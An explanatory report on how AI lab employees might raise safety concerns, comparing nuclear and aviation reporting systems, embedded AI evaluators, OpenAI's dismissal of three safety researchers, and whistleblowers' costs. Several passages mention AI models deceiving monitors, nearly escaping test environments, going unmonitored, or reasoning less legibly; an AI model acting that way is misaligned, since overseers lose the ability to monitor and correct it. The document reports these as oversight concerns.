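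Galatis spent about eighteen months trying to persuade his employer, Northeast Utilities, before he went to the NRC. He then learned that NRC staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. In August 1995 he and an activist group petitioned the agency to suspend the reactor's licence. The NRC's inspector general investigated the staff's handling of the matter and found in December that staff had failed to check the practice against the plant's licensing documents. TIME put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down, and the NRC later ordered the company to bring in outsiders to oversee its employee concerns programme. Two of the reactors restarted, the second in 1999.

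An authority can have a conflict of interest much like a manager's. The NRC had no stake in Millstone's electricity sales, but if Galatis was right, its inspectors had overlooked a breach of the licence for years. His report got further once it reached people who had not tolerated the practice, first in the inspector general's office and then in the press. An AI authority would need an office like the inspector general's, especially if its staff had reviewed and approved a developer's safety framework.

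Millstone is weaker evidence about how the NRC treats an ordinary concern. Journalists wrote about Galatis because the system had failed him, and concerns that are resolved routinely rarely get coverage. The case also does not show that an accident was close. Galatis had shown that the plant was operating outside its approved safety analysis, but not that the practice could never be safe, and in November 1995 the NRC amended the licence to allow the reactor to move a full core. The researcher's evidence about the faulty test has the same limit.

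### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, water containing boric acid leaked through cracks in the reactor's lid and ate away the steel for years, and no worker's report brought the danger to light. In March 2002, workers making repairs found a cavity about the size of a football. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to keep the fuel from overheating.

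Earlier warning signs included filters in the containment building that kept clogging with rust and boric acid, and a photograph from April 2000 that showed reddish deposits running down the lid. The NRC's inspectors had access to the photograph but did not act on it. In August 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks in similar parts, the agency asked vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February as a compromise. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision, but the agency's chairman disputed that.

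An allegation programme can only act on dangers that someone recognises and reports. Many people at Davis-Besse saw part of the problem, but small leaks of boric acid were common, so each part had an innocent explanation. The people who knew most had reasons to keep quiet. One engineer at the plant said he had pressed managers to clean the lid properly, but in 2008 a jury convicted him of misleading the NRC about its condition. An employee who has signed a reassuring document may be unable to report a danger without incriminating himself. The same could happen at an AI company whose staff certify test results before a launch.

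No timely report from a worker is known, so the case cannot show how the NRC would have handled one. But it shows that an expert authority with inspectors at the site can miss gradual damage and may hesitate to impose a costly shutdown when the evidence is incomplete. Officials warned that an AI company's safety tests were gradually getting weaker would face the same difficulty, with less experience.

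### A neutral recipient

Aviation's best-known reporting system began after a crash that an internal report at another airline might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA.

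The internal channel had worked for United, but other airlines faced the same danger. AI developers have a similar problem. A method for getting around one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's, so a developer that fixes the fault without telling others protects only its own users.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead, as a neutral party. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

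A report goes through the following steps:

1. The reporter describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate part of the form.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report within a few working days and look for hazards that cannot wait.
3. They may phone the reporter to ask questions.
4. NASA returns the part of the form with the name on it, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
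5. Analysts remove other identifying details, such as the airline, before adding the report to a public database.

NASA returns reporters' names to them, which protects them better than a promise of secrecy because NASA soon has no names to disclose. The NRC keeps the names of workers who report concerns, so it has to guard them for years against disclosure to courts, Congress and colleagues. The disadvantage of NASA's approach is that nobody can ask a reporter further questions months later.

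The stamped slip also gives pilots limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the event, or of learning about the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents, and events that show a lack of competence do not qualify. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible authorities with the names attached.

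These conditions would give immunity for only part of the researcher's case. Her team ran the wrong test by mistake, which is the kind of error the immunity is meant to bring to light. Her manager deliberately chose to ship anyway, so he would get no immunity. A more basic difference is that pilots fear the FAA because it can take away their licences, and the FAA can remove that fear by promising not to. An AI researcher has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer, which an agency's promise of immunity would not bind.

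If analysts find an urgent hazard, NASA alerts an organization that can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. The alert describes the hazard without identifying the reporter. NASA cannot order the recipient to act, so the response time depends on the recipient. Many alerts concern problems with an obvious remedy, such as confusing runway markings or an error on a chart.

### What voluntary reports can and cannot show

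The ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected around two million since 1976. How many accidents it has prevented is harder to determine, because NASA can point to charts corrected after an alert but not to crashes that would otherwise have happened. American airline travel became far safer over the same decades, but engines, cockpit warning systems and pilot training also improved, so the reporting system does not explain all of the gain.

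The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of incidents. NASA warns that because reporting is voluntary, the total shows only the minimum number of times something happened. Michal Tamuz, a researcher who studied the system in the 1980s, found that reports rose after the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft flying too close together. Pilots and controllers who expected the FAA to catch them had more to gain from immunity. An increase in reports may therefore reflect more danger, better detection or more fear of punishment.

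Even a large, accurate collection of reports does not help if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had warned about helicopters near the airport for years, including in reports to NASA. The National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this information before the crash but had not moved the helicopter route.

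The collision is a serious objection to relying on a neutral recipient alone. NASA had protected the pilots and published their warnings, but it was up to the FAA to decide what to do about the route. A system that collected reports of near misses from AI companies would also need someone with a duty to respond to patterns in those reports, ideally by a deadline and in public.

### Programmes shared by airline, union and regulator

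Most large American airlines also have Aviation Safety Action Programs. The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints one member of a committee that reviews employees' reports. The members try to agree unanimously on a response, such as retraining a crew or rewriting a checklist. If they accept a report, the FAA does not seek a penalty and the airline normally agrees not to discipline the employee. The agreements exclude crimes, drug and alcohol offences, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

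The committee can do more with a report than NASA can. It knows which airline and flight the report concerns, it can compare the account with the aircraft's recorded data, and the airline's member can have a procedure changed within days. But the employee must trust all three parties, including the employer. At American Airlines, the pilots' programme lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline. Pilots could still report to NASA, whose system did not require an agreement with their employer.

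Cooperation can also make a regulator too lenient. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on dozens of aircraft. An FAA supervisor with close ties to the airline let it keep flying them for several days before finishing the checks. Two FAA inspectors objected internally and eventually went to Congress. This happened under a different voluntary programme, in which companies disclose their own violations, but a shared committee carries the same risk.

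AI companies could adopt this design for some technical concerns. A committee with one member from the company, one from an authority and one chosen by the staff could have looked at the researcher's logs and agreed on a rerun within a week. Few employees of frontier developers have a union to appoint the third member, so they would need another way to choose someone management could not remove. The committee would be less suited to an accusation that executives had knowingly misled the authority, because it works by negotiation and such an accusation needs an investigator.

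### Boeing's delegated certification staff

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role when it developed the 737 MAX, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The Boeing employees knew the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

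Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which had investigated, reported several cases where Boeing's authorised staff knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay he considered potentially catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that the authorised staff who knew about this had passed it on. In 2013, an authorised employee also agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which could help Boeing avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

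In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the authorised staff who responded said they had encountered undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS. Some staff may have thought the matter was minor, or that somebody else had told the FAA.

The Boeing employees who reported to the FAA were supposed to combine an insider's knowledge with a regulator's independence. In practice, although reporting was part of their job, it could harm their careers at Boeing. The FAA also came to depend on them, because it had few other ways to learn what Boeing's engineers knew.

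Having the FAA employ every reviewer directly would not have been enough, because an authority that has the facts can still misjudge how much time it has to act. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

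In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with those people. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. A law that relied on AI developers' safety staff to certify models for the government would create the same problem unless someone outside the company controlled their pay and job security.

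### What AI lacks

First, no American authority has access to frontier AI developers comparable to the NRC's access to nuclear plants. The NRC oversees 95 reactors and spends thousands of hours inspecting each one, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. It also bases inspectors at the plants. When a worker reports a problem with a pump, an inspector may already know the pump, the maintenance team and whether the operator has answered past questions honestly.

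AI also lacks agreed standards. Galatis could compare 65 hours with 250, and the FAA can compare an aircraft's altitude with the one the controller assigned. For many dangerous abilities of AI models, experts do not agree on which test to use or what score should stop a release. A developer's safety framework only partly makes up for this, because the company wrote it and can change it, whereas nuclear operators need the NRC's approval for important changes to their licences.

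Finally, AI has few comparable incidents. NASA's analysts can recognise a confusing landing approach because dozens of crews have described the same one, and aircraft and procedures change slowly. AI developers may replace a model within months, and a failure in one may not recur in the next. There are also so few frontier developers that it would be hard to hide a company's identity in a report without removing the technical details that made it useful.

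This last gap is the easiest to start closing. Developers already have near misses, such as a monitor that failed to detect a model's deception or a test environment that a model almost escaped. A neutral body with technical staff could collect reports of these and warn other developers, without waiting for Congress to create a licensing system. It would help most with honest mistakes and with faults that several companies share. If a company knew about a danger and decided to release the model anyway, an employee would still need an authority that could stop the release.

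## Independent evaluators, confidential advisers and the public

The researcher with the faulty test could also turn to someone outside her company and the government. An independent evaluator might check her claim, an adviser could help her decide what to do with it, and a journalist could publish it. None of them can postpone the launch, and American law rarely protects workers who tell an evaluator or a journalist.

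### Evaluators inside the company

Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested models from outside, through an interface much like the one customers use. Such testing tells them little about how a developer monitors and contains its models in-house. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) recommends placing evaluators inside the company, with the same access as an employee who does similar work. METR carried out the first such assessment over three weeks at Anthropic. The second followed the Hugging Face breach. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done.

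They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of it to AI agents, whose output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to a post by Greenblatt quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Even so, the report showed how large the incident had been.

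In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with METR staff, except in certain categories it thought likely to leak, such as model architectures. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported these terms.

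In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see more than outside evaluators usually do, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo and Transluce may interview, and it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships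 over time.

### What a worker can tell an evaluator

Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts these assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so the employee cannot use Apollo as a confidential channel. OpenAI says that the assessors can ask to speak to more people, but if they asked for someone by name, the company would learn who had something to say.

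Approved employees can talk to Apollo, but Apollo may not be able to publish what they say. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because staff can be wrong and an assessor should check what they say. Employees' tips can still be useful under this rule. If the researcher told an assessor which version of the model her team had tested, the assessor could request the logs and report what it found.

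But if her company had a programme like OpenAI's, her concern would probably fall outside it. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards during training and internal use, while her test concerns misuse by customers after release.

### Escalation from a safety officer to the government

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree in advance on what happens to a serious finding. They propose three tiers:

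1. The evaluator reports the finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the company's response.
2. If the finding is particularly serious or the company does not resolve it, the evaluator takes it to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. In exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator sends a government body a largely unredacted report.

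The second and third tiers let the evaluator bypass a safety officer or a board that sides with management. An official would find an evaluator's report much easier to use than an anonymous letter, because the evaluator has already done the technical work.

Companies can act quickly when a fix is cheap. METR found a bug that left some of the activity of Anthropic's agents unmonitored, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, apparently without a formal escalation procedure. Companies may act more slowly on a finding that would delay a launch. The proposal leaves open which criteria should trigger escalation. Each tier would also need a time limit for urgent findings, or customers could be using the model before the board had met. Developers have most reason to resist reports to government, which could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. While embedded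 assessments remain voluntary, developers can refuse to host evaluators who insist on being able to make such reports.

The paper also recommends that individual evaluators be free to go to an authority if the agreed procedure fails, without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. SB 53 does not protect evaluators, so in California this freedom would depend largely on the contract. An evaluation organisation may be reluctant to press for this protection in the contract, since it needs developers to invite it back.

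### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after examining their contact with an outside expert. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so people could monitor it. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

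That summer, Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni posted a link to it on OpenAI's Slack, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Meanwhile, Korbak was communicating with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

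On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date.

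*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI first told reporters the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, its research leaders published a longer statement, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. They called the policies clear, described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed publicly, and denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

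The researchers answered in interviews, in posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), an open letter to the company's oversight bodies.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
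| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake within minutes |

All three deny leaking to The Information or ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt also denies being the source. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which makes the reason she says OpenAI gave her harder to understand.

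Nobody disputes that OpenAI checked the phones, that Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages, or that the company had assigned Korbak to work with METR. But OpenAI has never published what information it thinks the three researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke. The researchers say they never received a written explanation either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI punished the researchers for leaking information, using an unapproved app or giving unwelcome advice. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and a full account of a leak might repeat the secret, but the company could still have named the rule.

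On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Their letter also cited a report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the letter.

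### When authorised contact becomes a leak

Part of the difficulty was that Greenblatt had two roles. He was helping METR investigate OpenAI with the company's consent, but also campaigning for an industry agreement about model designs, which are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. A conversation with him could be authorised work or a leak, depending on its subject. Even when employees have permission to speak to someone, there may be limits on what they can say and which app they can use.

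The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it, but OpenAI calls its policies clear. Both could be right if the general rule on confidential information was clear but nobody had worked out how to apply it to an evaluator. Korbak calls the disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also made the dispute harder to settle, because they destroy the record that could show an employee had kept to the rules.

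*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026), argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. The public evidence isn't enough to support this claim, because OpenAI says the misconduct went further. Whoever is right, other employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable.

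A written rule could have prevented much of this by naming the people an employee may talk to, the subjects they may discuss, and a channel that keeps a record. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, employees know that they can't discuss architectures with METR but can discuss most other things. OpenAI's list of approved staff is also clear, but employees who aren't on it can't approach Apollo without the company finding out.

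SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported a danger to METR, because an evaluator is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority. The three researchers have a better claim to protection for the concerns they raised with managers, if those concerns involved a danger that the law covers. An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

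### Advisers who don't need the secret

A worker can often find out whether a concern is serious without revealing anything confidential. AIWI runs a free service for this called Third Opinion. The worker contacts AIWI through an anonymous online tool, and its staff help phrase a question that contains no company secrets. They then put the question to independent experts and pass back the answers.

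The researcher might ask whether a low score from a model that refused most of the questions shows what the model could do without its refusals. Any specialist in dangerous-capability tests could answer no in a few minutes, without knowing which company was involved. But finding a specialist may take days, and the answer would only confirm what she already suspects. It might still help, because her manager could no longer dismiss the problem as one person's opinion. The specialist could not tell her whether the product's other safeguards make the mistake harmless, since that depends on details she must not share. A very specific question could also identify her, because the field is small and many people in it know one another.

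She can tell her own lawyer more. Lawyers must keep what clients tell them confidential, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to lawyers as well as officials, again only for suspected breaches of law. A lawyer can tell her which recipients the law covers, remove identifying details from a report, and contact the attorney general without naming her. This may take a day or two of her ten, but it could keep her from sending the report to someone who cannot legally protect her. The lawyer probably won't be able to judge the test, so she may need a technical adviser as well. She should avoid contacting either on a company device. The OpenAI investigation suggests that even a personal phone may not stay private, since an employee who refuses to unlock it may fear losing her job.

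An escrow service holds a dated report and passes it on only when someone else files a matching one. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in 2012 to help people who would speak up if they knew they were not alone. Psst, a non-profit that Scorah co-founded, offers technology workers an encrypted online safe, and its lawyers can look for others with the same concern. A company finds two matching reports harder to dismiss than one, and neither worker has to come forward alone.

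The drawback is that a match may never come. Suppose five of the researcher's colleagues know about the faulty test and each has a 10% chance of filing a report before the launch. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one files is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If 40 people had noticed that safety tests were getting shorter, the chance would be about 99%. Escrow is therefore better suited to a slow decline that many people can see than to an urgent fault that only a few know about. A match also does not prove that the concern is right, because two members of a team can make the same mistake.

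### Whether the law protects going public

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosure of a breach in three situations:

- the worker has already reported to an authority, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the Directive's time limit for feedback;
- the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, as in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible;
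- the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

Someone who has reported only to the company and heard nothing does not meet the first condition. If the researcher worked in Paris, she could not wait three months for an authority to respond, so she would probably have to argue that the danger was imminent, which a faulty test cannot show. Her case would be stronger if the company were about to publish the model's weights, because it could not recall them afterwards. If the model were to run only on the company's servers, a court might ask why she had not gone to the AI Office first.

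The Directive also shields her from liability for revealing secrets only if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach. She could tell a newspaper that the test was invalid, but she would have no good reason to hand over the test's questions about biological weapons. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers dangers to health and safety as well as illegal conduct. It can protect someone who tells the press about an exceptionally serious failure, if the disclosure was reasonable and not made for personal gain.

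American statutes mostly protect reports to people who can investigate them. SB 53 and New York's section 740 protect reports to certain people in the company and in government, but not to journalists. In 2011 a federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. It held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress, but not to the press.

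Federal civil servants have broader protection. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, and shortly afterward planned to take marshals off some long flights. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, complained to a supervisor and to an inspector general's office, then told a reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan within about a day. It later fired MacLean, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected his disclosure. His warning worked quickly, partly because anyone could understand it and the agency could easily reverse its decision. A faulty capability test takes much longer to explain, and an employee of an AI company would not have MacLean's legal protection.

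One argument for leaving the press out of these laws is that an authority can check a claim before acting on it, while nobody can take back a published secret or fully undo a false accusation. But this assumes that an authority can act on the danger, so the argument is weaker in the United States.

### Resignations and petitions in 2026

Staff can also give their opinions publicly without revealing secrets. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Such statements show that people with inside knowledge are worried, but they give readers no evidence to check.

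In the most prominent resignation, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face breach. His widely shared warning was that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Staff at several companies had also signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to control the speed of AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Wang put the total at 1,386 and guessed this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers.

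After Coxon resigned, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing, and both promised to admit embedded evaluators. It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced them, because the breach and METR's report had already caused alarm, and Coxon said the report had strongly affected him too. OpenAI's assessors started on narrower terms than Altman had offered. The petition had asked for government action, but at the start of December Congress was still debating what to require of frontier developers.

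Resigning would do little about the faulty test. The researcher would lose access to the logs the day she left, and she would risk a lawsuit if she told reporters what was in them. She could say she no longer trusted the company's testing, but her former manager could reply that the previous model had passed, and readers would have no way to know before the launch whom to believe.

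## What each route costs the whistleblower and the developer

The researcher with the faulty test will want to know how each route could harm her before she chooses one. Her employer could also be harmed if a worker reports outside the company or if the company suppresses a report. Nobody has measured these harms among AI developers, so the best figures come from people who accused other kinds of companies of fraud.

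### What happened to people who sued over fraud

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and receive a share of any money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The lawsuit stays secret while the Department of Justice investigates, typically for about two years. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used court records from suits filed between 1994 and 2012 to identify 1,635 employees who had sued, and traced 1,168 of them through public records.

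Of the employees in the study, 897 had reported internally before suing. By their own account, companies ignored 60% of their reports and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. Companies fired 37% of these employees, harassed 16% and demoted 6%. Only about a fifth described no retaliation. Because the lawsuits began in secret, much of the retaliation was probably a response to the internal reports and came before employers knew about the suits.

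Dey and colleagues used a professional networking site to follow the careers of 89 whistleblowers from publicly listed companies. On average, they started a new job 1.1 years after leaving the old one. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry.

The researchers then matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues who had similar jobs at the same company and had not sued. The whistleblowers' incomes fell by 7.3% to 8.6%, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, relative to their colleagues' incomes, and the gap was still there ten years later. The whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments and liens (legal claims on their property for unpaid debts), especially in the first year. They were no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce.

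These income figures are imprecise because the study had no salary data and used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead. A whistleblower who lost a year's pay but stayed in the same house would show no loss. The matched colleagues may also have differed from the whistleblowers in personality, or may not have known about the fraud.

Dey and colleagues compare these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's 20% share. That would cover an income loss of $6,500 a year for more than two decades. But more than four in five whistleblowers would receive nothing, and the others waited an average of four years.

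The sample leaves out people whose company fixed the problem after an internal report and people who gave up, since neither group had a reason to sue. It also leaves out roughly 2,500 suits from the period that were still sealed, some because the whistleblower still worked for the company and had persuaded the judge to keep them that way. People who were doing well may also have been more likely to keep an online profile. The researcher would not normally qualify for a reward, because a dangerous model is not a fraud on the government unless, for example, the company misled a government customer about it.

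### Whether going outside brings more retaliation

Studies that compare internal and external reporters reach opposite conclusions. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, reviewed 102 American retaliation cases from 2010 to 2018. The employee had reported only internally in 91% of the cases, only to the government in 5%, and through both channels in 4%. The paper concludes that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation.

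Their figures cannot show this, because they count court cases but not how many people reported by each route. Suppose 950 workers report internally and 50 report to an authority, and employers punish one in five of each group. The victims will be 190 internal reporters and 10 external ones, so internal reporters will make up 95% of the cases even though the route made no difference. Kohn's law firm also represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result. He and his colleagues may still be right that an employer can't punish someone for a confidential outside report it never learns about.

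In a study of 33 wrongfully fired whistleblowers, *Internal vs. external whistleblowers*, Dworkin and Baucus (1998) found that those who had reported externally suffered more extensive retaliation than those who had reported internally. But the external whistleblowers also had stronger evidence of wrongdoing, so their employers may have felt more threatened by that evidence than by the choice to report externally. Since everyone in the study had lost their job, it can't show which route makes dismissal more likely.

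A simple comparison of the costs of internal and external reporting is misleading because people usually report internally first. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) examined 868 cases from a British advice line. Workers usually raised a concern internally two or even three times before going outside, if they went outside at all. By then, their relationship with their managers had often broken down. A survey that records only the last recipient will make the outside report look like the cause of hostility that began months earlier. People may also go outside over more serious concerns, and the study did not measure how serious each concern was.

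*Whistleblowing*, an earlier report on the same callers by Public Concern at Work, the charity that ran the advice line, shows more retaliation after repeated attempts to raise a concern. Among callers who described a response from management, 24% lost their jobs after the first attempt, 29% after the second and 32% after the third. Formal punishment short of dismissal, such as demotion or suspension, rose from 33% to 50%. But workers whose managers responded well had no reason to try again, so the later figures come from the more hostile workplaces.

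The same report gives some reason to think that going to a regulator protects whistleblowers. Among callers who went to a regulator on their second attempt, 16% lost their jobs, compared with 29% for all recipients. Those who went to a regulator first were also dismissed less often, but they faced informal reprisals such as ostracism more often. Employers may be more careful when they know an authority is watching. The numbers are small, though, and people who call an advice line are more likely than others to be in trouble. Only four of the 1,000 callers had gone to the media first, so the data cannot show how that route affects whistleblowers.

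*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), a survey of 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations, is a better guide to the overall risk. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 42% said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. Managers and compliance staff, describing cases they knew about, put the figure at 34%. Many of the organisations had an unusual interest in handling reports well, so treatment elsewhere may be worse on average.

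Bad treatment was most common when a report combined a public danger with a workplace grievance. Managers said it happened in 54% of those cases. The researcher should therefore keep her complaint about the faulty test separate from any complaint about her manager, even if both are justified.

### Equity, visas and a small job market

An employee of a frontier developer can lose much more than $6,500 a year. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, of which 44% to 57% (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) is equity. The $140,000 expected reward in the fraud study would replace about three months of the median engineer's pay.

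Equity usually vests in stages over several years, and an employee who loses their job normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested. If the researcher's next batch vests in a month, she can feel pressure without any threat from a manager. According to Ganz and Koch, a worker who won a retaliation case could probably recover lost equity, but existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly say so. A court would also have to decide what the shares were worth, which is difficult when the company is private and its value has doubled since the dismissal.

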